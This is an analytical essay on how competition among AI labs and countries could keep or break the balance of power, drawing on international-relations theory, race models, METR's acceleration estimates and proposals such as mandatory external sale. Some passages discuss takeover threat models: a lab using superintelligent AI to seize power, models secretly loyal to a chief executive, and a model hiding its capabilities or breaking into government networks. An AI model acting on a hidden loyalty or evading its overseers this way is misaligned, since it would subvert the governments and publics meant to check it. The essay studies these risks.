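# Which forms of competition among AI labs and countries would keep power balanced

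## What a balance of power is and how AI could upset it

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no actor can dominate the others, because they can still resist or stop it. European governments invoked the idea when they formed coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon, and in the twentieth century it became a central concept of international relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another. Its origins are partly domestic, however. Andersen's *Genealogy of the Balance of Power* traces the concept to England and to a republican tradition of thought about power inside a single country.

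AI has renewed interest in the balance of power because a few companies in two countries build most of the leading systems. If those systems come to do much of the work that power depends on, such as weapons design, intelligence and administration, whoever controls the best ones might be able to ignore resistance from everyone else.

AI could upset three balances of power. The first is between states, which in AI chiefly concerns the United States and China. The second is between frontier labs, the companies or projects that build some of the most capable AI models. The third is between those who command AI and everyone else within a country, which includes the balance between a government and its citizens, between a lab's owners and the public, and among the branches of government. *Balance of Power*, an encyclopedia essay, describes how early Americans set public servants against one another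 so that excess would be less likely and citizens would need less vigilance to prevent it. One balance can improve while another worsens. A government that merges its country's labs into one project may keep up with a foreign rival, but in doing so remove the competitors that could have checked it at home.

The term is also used more loosely, which causes confusion. The political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight meanings in 1953. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, cite the American National Security Strategy of 2002, in which the Bush administration sought "a balance of power that favors human freedom" and meant a world where the United States was the dominant state. By the definition above, a world under one well-meaning leader is not balanced, whatever its other merits.

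### What it takes to build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a lab runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network on thousands of specialised chips, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the data slightly better. The lab then trains the network further on tasks, rewarding good answers and successful work. The result is a file of parameters. Running the model also takes chips, and a lab with more of them can run more copies at once. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, therefore governs both how capable a lab's best system is and how much work it can do.

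Many leaders of frontier labs rely on scaling laws, the finding that performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow. Building frontier models is therefore expensive. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip clusters, by performance, in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Talent is more evenly divided. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, though the United States attracts the best of them. Most American funding is private. Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

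Frontier AI needs so much computing power that most states and companies cannot build it, and outsiders can count, tax, withhold or inspect that computing power. In *AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND study, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) took a different view. They held that data and computing power were widely available and that AI offered governments no obvious input to control. They sketched four futures, in which AI was controlled by American companies, the American government, a Chinese coalition of firms and institutes, or an international consortium.

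### How states balance, and how often they fail

*Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2024) describes two ways a state can balance against a rival that threatens to become overwhelming. In internal balancing it builds up its own strength, and in external balancing it forms alliances. Internal balancing includes emulation, in which weaker states copy the leader's technology and institutions. Companies do comparable things when they raise capital, poach engineers or form partnerships, but unlike states, they have courts above them to enforce their contracts.

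Scholars have long disagreed about how many great powers make a system stable. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that two are safer than many, because each superpower knows who its rival is, watches it closely and answers every gain promptly, with no third power to leave the job to. Waltz (2000) added that competition among many powers is more complicated because their comparative capabilities are harder to judge. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued the opposite, that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two poles toward many. With more powers there are more relationships (ten pairs among five states, compared with one between two), and no state can fix all its attention on one enemy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has since argued that the number of poles correlates only weakly with war, and that leaders' uncertainty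 and appetite for risk matter more.

Neither side's argument in this debate fully applies to AI. In a footnote, Deutsch and Singer set aside the effects of any radical change in the effectiveness of weapons, which is the kind of change at issue with AI. The debate is also about war, and the absence of war doesn't show that power is balanced, since one member of the system may have already won. Whether balances of power survive at all is a separate question, and the historical record is discouraging.

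Balance-of-power theorists had drawn their evidence almost entirely from modern Europe and the twentieth century. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) used other periods and regions to test Waltz's claim that "hegemony leads to balance" in every age. The nine scholars compared eight cases, including Assyria and its neighbours, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia down to 1900. The companion volume by Kaufman and colleagues sets out the design. The scholars classed a system as hierarchic once a single unit dominated most of it politically and militarily. Besides the outcome, they examined whether the threatened states armed, formed alliances and copied the leader, even if those states lost.

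Kaufman and colleagues write that domination won "over and over again". Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin each overcame neighbours who together might have stopped them. Wohlforth and colleagues count all eight cases against the universal theory. Because the cases were not chosen at random, they can't show how often balancing fails, but they are enough to refute a law that admits no exceptions. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and also found strong reasons not to treat equilibrium as the normal condition of international relations. The theory still has defenders, such as Stephen Walt (2026), who thinks in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that nobody should be surprised at how other countries have reacted to Donald Trump's threats. But even if countries do tend to push back, they may do so too late or too weakly to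 succeed.

Balancing can fail because resistance to a would-be hegemon benefits every threatened state, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. Some join the stronger side for a share of the spoils. States also disagree about who the real threat is, and the rising power makes separate deals with them to keep them from resisting. Internal reform is slow too, because it hurts powerful people who can block it. Domination was especially likely when the leader could administer what it conquered, so that each gain added to its strength, and when no new great power arrived from outside the system. Modern Europe escaped domination partly because Russia and the United States entered the system.

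### Why a state may fight before it falls behind

When balancing is slow, a threatened state also has the option of attacking while it still can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains when this becomes rational. He starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war destroys things and both sides should therefore prefer a settlement. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. B can offer A exactly what A would get by fighting and still be better off by d than in a war. If both sides know the odds, there is always a bargain that each prefers to fighting.

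When the odds of winning a war are about to shift, the rising state can avert an attack only by promising its "temporarily strong adversary", in Powell's phrase, at least as much over time as that adversary could seize now. But the rising state will want to break this promise once it is stronger, and no authority above the two states can enforce it. The adversary foresees this, so it attacks before the odds shift.

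An example with invented numbers shows why the size and speed of the shift matter. Suppose the territory yields 1 in each of two periods, the winner of a war keeps the whole yield, and war destroys a tenth of it in both periods. The stronger state would win today with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 to it. If it waits, it can receive at most 1 today, and tomorrow its rival will concede only what the state could then win by force. If its probability of winning slips to 0.6, tomorrow is worth 0.54 and the total can reach 1.54, so a generous offer today keeps the peace. If the probability falls to 0.2, tomorrow is worth only 0.18. Waiting then brings at most 1.18, which is less than 1.44, so the state fights because no credible offer is large enough.

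Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that bring future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, because conceding them makes the next demand harder to refuse. He also describes a separate route to war, in which a state may attack because it expects to lose more by deterring a rival forever than by fighting once to remove the threat.

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen rivalries over five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. That count depends on which rivalries are included, and it does not show that fear of decline caused each war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid economic shifts in power are exceedingly rare. Ordinary growth shifts the balance a little each year, which leaves rivals time to reach a bargain. The historical record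 therefore offers only limited reassurance about AI, which could cause a large, rapid shift.

### What AI changes

States need years to balance against a rival, because it takes that long to build chip factories and power stations or to negotiate and equip an alliance. A lead in AI is the number of months a follower would need, at the current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. A capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at a given moment. A lead of a few months represents a wider capability gap when progress is faster.

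AI progress could speed up sharply through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. AI already does part of the leading labs' research. Segal warns that if such systems improve themselves rapidly while development remains extremely expensive, the followers may never catch up. Power would then be what the historical studies call cumulative, with each gain helping to produce the next, as conquest did for an empire that could administer its provinces. High costs would also keep out newcomers like those that saved the European balance.

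The extreme result of this process would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. The holder of a better model would gain such an advantage only by turning the model's intellectual superiority into the power to coerce, for instance by disabling an opponent's weapons through cyberattack, before rivals could respond. A rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate, even if its models are far behind. Leaked ideas, engineers who change jobs and stolen files also help rivals imitate the leader faster. The concern is that the lead could grow faster than imitation reduces it.

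Two other features of AI make a response harder. First, outsiders can see a fleet or an army but may not know what a lab's newest model can do, and uncertainty about a threat has long delayed coalitions. Second, allies can use two weaker armies together against a stronger one, but they can't combine two weaker models into a better one unless they also pool their chips and researchers.

Speed also worsens the commitment problem. A nuclear-armed state that trails in AI may be strong today but expect to be helpless in two years, like Powell's temporarily strong adversary. Its rival could promise restraint, but the rival's future government would have far more power and little reason to keep the promise.

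AI could upset the balance of power within a country in different ways. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse an order, but AI systems may one day do their work. A lab may also understand its technology better than the officials who regulate it. Segal thinks a lab that achieved superintelligence might even be able to seize power, and he sees no settled balance between American AI firms and the state now.

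### Five tests

From this theory come five questions to put to any arrangement for AI, whether a market, a treaty or a national project.

1. How large a gap can open before others respond? The answer depends on the speed of progress, on how soon rivals learn of an advance, and on how long they need to copy it or to assemble a coalition.

2. Who can stop the leader? A check needs an actor with the means to use it and a motive to do so in time. Many potential opponents, each waiting for another to move, did not save the neighbours of Assyria.

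3. Who has access to the strongest systems? A court, a rival company or an allied government that works with much weaker AI than the actor it is meant to check may be unable to see what that actor is doing. Access also differs from ownership, because an owner can withdraw it in a dispute.

4. Does the arrangement reward rushing or striking first? As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, Powell showed that an advantage to the first attacker works like a sudden shift in power, since a state that holds back hands the advantage to its opponent. A race in which the winner takes everything creates similar pressure without a shot fired.

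5. What happens when someone defects? An agreement is only as good as the others' ability to notice a breach and to recover from it before the cheat has pulled away. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, bears directly on the commitment problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, for example, propose fitting AI chips with a processor that could vouch for what the chip has done and limit what it will do. If rivals came to trust such a device, a state could bind its future self in a way that Powell's rising power cannot.

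## Several rival companies at the frontier

In the United States, private companies compete to build the best models, and three are at the frontier: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the three have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Eight days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists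 the two together at the top of the index.

Small differences on this scale mean little. Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166, when Lee wrote *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, to 169 by October. The ranking also depends on the field. In Lee's comparison, Astra set a record in mathematics, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

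The companies are further apart on GDPx, a harder test that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. On November 26, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2 and 10.9 percent for Google's best model. Safety filters lowered the two leading models' scores by making them refuse some tasks, so Google may be further behind than the scores suggest. But positions change quickly. Earlier in the year SemiAnalysis had predicted the demise of Google's Gemini models, and Kan and colleagues now admit that this was wrong.

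### What rivals can check

A customer who dislikes one company's prices or conduct can move to another. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) describes returning to OpenAI's coding tool about a week after a new model came out, despite having built an automated assistant on Claude. That is one blogger's experience, but the companies behave as if customers might leave. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than the model it replaced, and up to 30 percent faster.

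Competition also discourages labs from keeping their best models to themselves. A lab that did so while a rival sold an equally good model would lose revenue it needs to train the next one.

Rivals are also well placed to expose misconduct. They understand the technology, and they can buy and test each other's models, hire each other's staff, and profit from a competitor's embarrassment. But they have less reason to speak up about a fault they share, and they can't test a model that another company uses only internally.

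Cotra's essay adds that an equal competitor is useful for defence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. If a government suspects that one company's model is hiding something or could break into government networks, it can use a similarly capable model from another company to look for the problem.

Rivalry among American companies benefits other countries less, since all three suppliers answer to one foreign government. Segal adds that large technology firms could themselves cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

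### How a lead of months becomes a capability gap

These checks need rivals that are nearly equal. Whether they are still nearly equal when one has a three-month lead depends on how fast AI is progressing. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

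If a follower is L months behind and horizons double every D months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. With a 3-month lead and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is 2^0.83, or about 1.8, so when the follower can do ten-hour tasks, the leader can do eighteen-hour tasks.

If AI took over so much of the research that progress ran ten times faster, but the lead stayed at 3 months, horizons would double every eleven days. The leader's horizon would then be about 320 (2^8.3) times as long as the follower's. If the follower's AI could do ten-hour tasks, the leader's could do 3,200-hour tasks, each of which would take a person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

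| Pace of progress | Gap from a 1-month lead | Gap from a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Twice today's | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| Five times today's | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| Ten times today's | 6.9 times | 320 times |

The figure of 320 is correct only if the follower keeps to the old pace, without copying the leader's discoveries, for the three months it needs to reach the level at which the leader sped up. If both companies sped up tenfold on the same day, the follower would reach the leader's old position in nine days, and the gap would stay at 1.8. The danger therefore comes from one company speeding up alone. Leaks, hiring and imitation would probably put the real gap between 1.8 and 320.

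The calculation also extends a trend in technical tasks far beyond any task that METR has tested, and it leaves out limits such as scarce chips or experiments that take a fixed time. A company whose model handles tasks 320 times longer would not have 320 times the power.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR looked for the start of such a speed-up at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

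Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

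METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR offered two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica doubts how far it applies to messier work. A doubling of the pace is also far short of a tenfold increase. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

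The assessment gives reason to think that outsiders might not notice a company pulling ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that rivals could catch up faster if they knew its methods, and is keeping them secret. The acceleration is also hard to see in public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at those models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

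The public also can't rely on a company to report promptly on itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Could one company outgrow every check?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argued in June 2026 that the leading company could become too powerful for anyone to check. The argument builds on the dependence on AI for defence described above. If a company is a few months ahead when AI begins to match human AI researchers, a rapid feedback loop could make its systems vastly stronger than any competitor's. Ordinary institutions and rival models would then be inadequate against them, and people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect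 ourselves from Claude".

The company could use that position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces after training it to follow the company's values or its chief executive's orders, so the state would depend on AI loyal to someone else. Or it could keep the AI for itself and use an enormous supply of superintelligent labour to develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

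A government can respond to this by sending police into a data centre, cutting off the electricity, arresting the executives or using its army. Cotra's scenario requires either that the company's advantage grow large before officials understand what is happening, or that officials depend on the company too much to act. Neither is far-fetched. Officials understand the technology less well than the labs do, and Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who observed in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. But the argument depends heavily on speed, as Cotra says. If the feedback loop is weak, or if rivals enter it at nearly the same time, the gap stays small enough for competitors and the state to respond.

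Keeping several companies level would solve the problem, but Cotra thinks this is hard to engineer and would leave each company less room for safety work. Cotra is more interested in legally requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to offer any model they use internally for sale to anyone outside.

### Testing the external-sale rule

The sale rule addresses the assumption that produced the factor of 320. If rivals can buy the model that is speeding up the leader's research, they speed up too, and the leader is nine days ahead instead of three months. The government and the public can also defend themselves with an AI as strong as the leader's own. Unlike a merger or a cap on development, the rule lets companies keep competing.

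One difficulty is that a company must use a model internally to some extent to test it, so the law would have to allow a delay before sale. During a six-week delay, the leader's time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.3 at today's pace, but about fourteenfold at ten times that pace. A delay that is harmless now would therefore defeat the rule when progress is much faster, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

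The strongest models are also the most dangerous to sell to everyone. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that in November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but released Mythos, the version without safeguards, only to vetted groups. A rule requiring companies to sell their strongest models would, read literally, put Mythos on general sale too, with whatever help it gives to hackers and bioweapon makers. But if selling the guarded version were enough to comply, rivals and defenders would lack the abilities they most need to match. A sensible compromise would require companies to sell the unguarded model to vetted buyers, including competitors and public agencies, from a list kept by someone independent of the company.

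A buyer with access to the leader's model may still not get the leader's power. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. A leader could also comply with the rule but set a prohibitive price or ration access. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues similarly that the fate of businesses built on top of models depends on who controls the infrastructure they need. An effective sale rule would therefore have to regulate price and volume, as governments do for electricity networks and other essential services. The leader's training methods, which Anthropic took care to redact, would still be private.

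Both of Cotra's rules need a third party to confirm that companies comply. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that this is possible, since an inspector with good access can learn which models a company uses and how capable they are. But METR was there by invitation and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. A legal regime would need inspectors that companies cannot turn away.

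The rule is much weaker against a company that wants to sell. If a model has a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, selling it widely spreads that loyalty to every office that buys the model. So a sale rule is a reasonable safeguard against hoarding if it covers price and delay, but it can't replace Cotra's other proposal or real competitors.

### The cost of a close race

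Competition keeps companies from dominating each other, but it may make them careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this risk as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

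Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The level of safety s that each team chooses depends on what the teams know about skill. If they know nobody's skill, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(ne), capped at 1, which is full safety. Below that cap, doubling either the number of teams n or their enmity e halves the level of safety. If each team knows only its own skill c, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), also capped at 1.

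If everyone's skill is public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose their skill differs by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stays behind only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can keep its lead only if its safety is at most Δ/e, a limit that falls as the gap in skill narrows.

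The following table works out the chance of disaster when enmity is total (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes disaster more likely in every row of the table. With two teams, disaster also becomes more likely with each addition to what they know. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this effect of information surprising. It creates a conflict for anyone who wants to keep power balanced. Outsiders must know how strong each company is to notice one pulling away, but a public league table such as Epoch's gives the racing companies the same knowledge.

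The model covers a single race in which teams choose their level of safety once, and it leaves out the regulators, customers and lawsuits that could penalize carelessness before the race ends. It also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. If several companies could expect to remain near the frontier afterwards, losing would be less bad, which the model represents as a lower e. In the case where teams know nothing, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety they choose, up to the maximum. A balance of power that companies expect to last would therefore reduce some of the pressure that makes a close race dangerous.

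### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial competition can lower companies' standards but believes that a responsible competitor can raise them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

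In terms of the race model, Amodei disputes that safety only slows a team down. If a reputation for care attracts better engineers, their skill makes up for part of the progress a team gives up for safety. If it made up for half, teams that knew nothing of each other's skill would choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum. The argument is stronger for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about than for a slow precaution that nobody outside would notice, such as spending another month testing an internal model.

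The evidence so far is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay he proposes laws that would require inspections and limit the speed of development, which suggests that he no longer expects setting a good example to be enough. Whether companies can agree to slow down is a separate question from whether competition alone will make them careful.

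### What could shrink the field

Rival frontier labs may be less independent than they look, because they depend on the same investors and suppliers of computing power. The AI Now Institute argues that the owners of the big cloud services, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are best placed to profit whichever models succeed. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned at a December 2025 panel that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute. In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a former Federal Trade Commission official argues that the cloud giants are also taking controlling stakes in AI companies and steering the industry to suit their own infrastructure. A supplier that is also an investor can influence what a lab builds without merging with it.

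Money is the other weak point. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres and related investment in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, according to Senate testimony by West (2026). West also cites Morgan Stanley analysts, who expect large technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. Investors have already shown some unease. Linford (2026) reported in *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout* that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion in value in early November 2026.

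A crash would hurt some AI companies more than others. According to a Fortune (2026) article on the railroad crash of 1873, the biggest technology companies have paid for much of their AI spending out of large profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic need to raise capital from the stock market or sovereign wealth funds. The two companies with the best models are therefore the most exposed to a loss of investor confidence, while Google, which trails them, could keep investing.

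Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, expects large firms to take advantage of a bust, and warns that one like those in the railroads could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railroads went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. It argues that the benefits of overbuilt infrastructure spread widely in earlier booms, but that the conditions for this are missing in AI. Models that anyone can download and run might be an exception, because they would remain available if the company that made them failed.

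The railroad comparison is limited because a rail line keeps its value for decades, while AI chips age quickly. A buyer in a crash would therefore mainly want a lab's researchers and models, which would make a takeover faster and easier to arrange than the purchase of a railroad. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement that begins after the damage is done is too slow for technology markets. If officials waited for a failing lab to announce a sale, the only buyers able to afford it might be the cloud companies that already supplied its computing power.

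## One national project

A government could end the rivalry among its frontier labs by merging them into a single national project. The best-known American proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. It listed the proposal first among its ten most important recommendations, and all twelve members approved the report.

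The Commission's proposed measures were less centralized than their namesake, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb under one military command. The Commission wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that faster permits for data centres might be one way for a public-private partnership to speed up AI. All of these measures could help several companies compete at once.

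*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that there was no commercial atomic bomb industry in 1942, while AI companies already have products, customers and investors. A government would therefore have to take over an industry instead of creating one.

Two years after the recommendation, private companies still build America's frontier models. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* contains no public proposal for an AGI programme, though its recommendation on competition with China in advanced technology is classified. The list calls for export-controlled chips to carry tracking technology and for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission's latest report, from November 2026, focuses on AI, chips and data security.

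US politicians have also discussed government ownership of part of the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a Senate bill, S. 4825, that would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund, which would get voting rights and seats on their boards. The bill would leave the companies separate, but a government with that much influence over each could coordinate them almost as if they had merged. President Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes too, but had released no details by July 2026. Some on the left want to go further. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for nationalizing the companies on the grounds that a dangerous industry is embedding itself in the security state.

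### The case for merging

A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it could spend longer on safety without losing customers to a less careful company. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough idea of the benefit. If China counts as one team, merging the three leading American companies reduces the number of teams from four to two. In the model, when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, this reduction doubles the safety each team chooses, up to the maximum. But two governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. If the merger also doubled the hostility between teams, safety would stay the same.

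Merging would also pool computing power. Segal estimates that the United States had five times China's share of AI chip clusters in May 2025. If three American companies divided that share equally while China put all its chips into one project, each company would have only about 1.7 times the Chinese project's computing power.

Merging the labs might also improve security. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the model without paying to train it, and when several labs are at the frontier, the thief can target the one with the weakest defences. If each of three labs had an independent 10 percent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 percent. A merged project would have one perimeter to defend and could draw on the government's expertise in protecting secrets.

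The last argument for a national project starts from Cotra's fear that AI could let its owner ignore everyone else. If it could, it arguably belongs with officials who answer to voters, legislators and courts, rather than with a chief executive who answers mainly to a board and shareholders.

### What would happen to racing and theft

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The research note found a clear direction for only two effects: a merger would reduce racing among Western labs, and it would concentrate power. The effects on racing with China and on theft could go either way.

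Merging the labs into one national project might reduce domestic racing only modestly, since teams inside the project can race each other. Regulation could also slow separate companies without a merger. A merger would end the companies' scrutiny of each other and any "race to the top" that competition brings.

How a national project would affect the race with China depends largely on the size of the American lead. A country far ahead can pause without being overtaken when its AI reaches roughly human level, which is when Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable. Speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing later. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and might do so more efficiently. Pavel and colleagues also expected an American takeover to make other governments start programmes for fear of being left behind. A merged project would probably be more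 bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A pause would also be politically harder if the government had justified the project by the need to beat China.

It is also uncertain whether merging the labs would make theft of their models less likely. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money for security, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. It might also have more staff and buildings than the separate labs combined. In the example above, merging helps only if the merged project's risk of theft stays below 27 percent. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep models from less capable thieves than from China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive.

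### Power inside the country

According to Forethought, a merger would concentrate power in three ways. The project would have more resources than any company, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to several. These conditions would make a coup easier. A secret loyalty would also be harder to find because fewer outside experts would be looking.

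The main weakness of the argument from public authority is that companies check the government as well as each other. A president who wanted to use AI against political opponents would have to persuade or coerce companies with their own lawyers, staff and customers. The government already has considerable leverage over these companies, but with a national project it would no longer need their cooperation.

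Another objection applies even if nobody abuses the project. In the republican tradition, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived, a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. A project able to overpower the rest of the world would put everyone in that position, including foreigners who had no vote on it. Its leaders might also change. People behave well partly because they depend on others who can object. Leaders who needed nobody's cooperation would lose that restraint, and the project would attract people who wanted its power. A merger could still be the least bad option, but its supporters should count this as a drawback even if they trust the people in charge.

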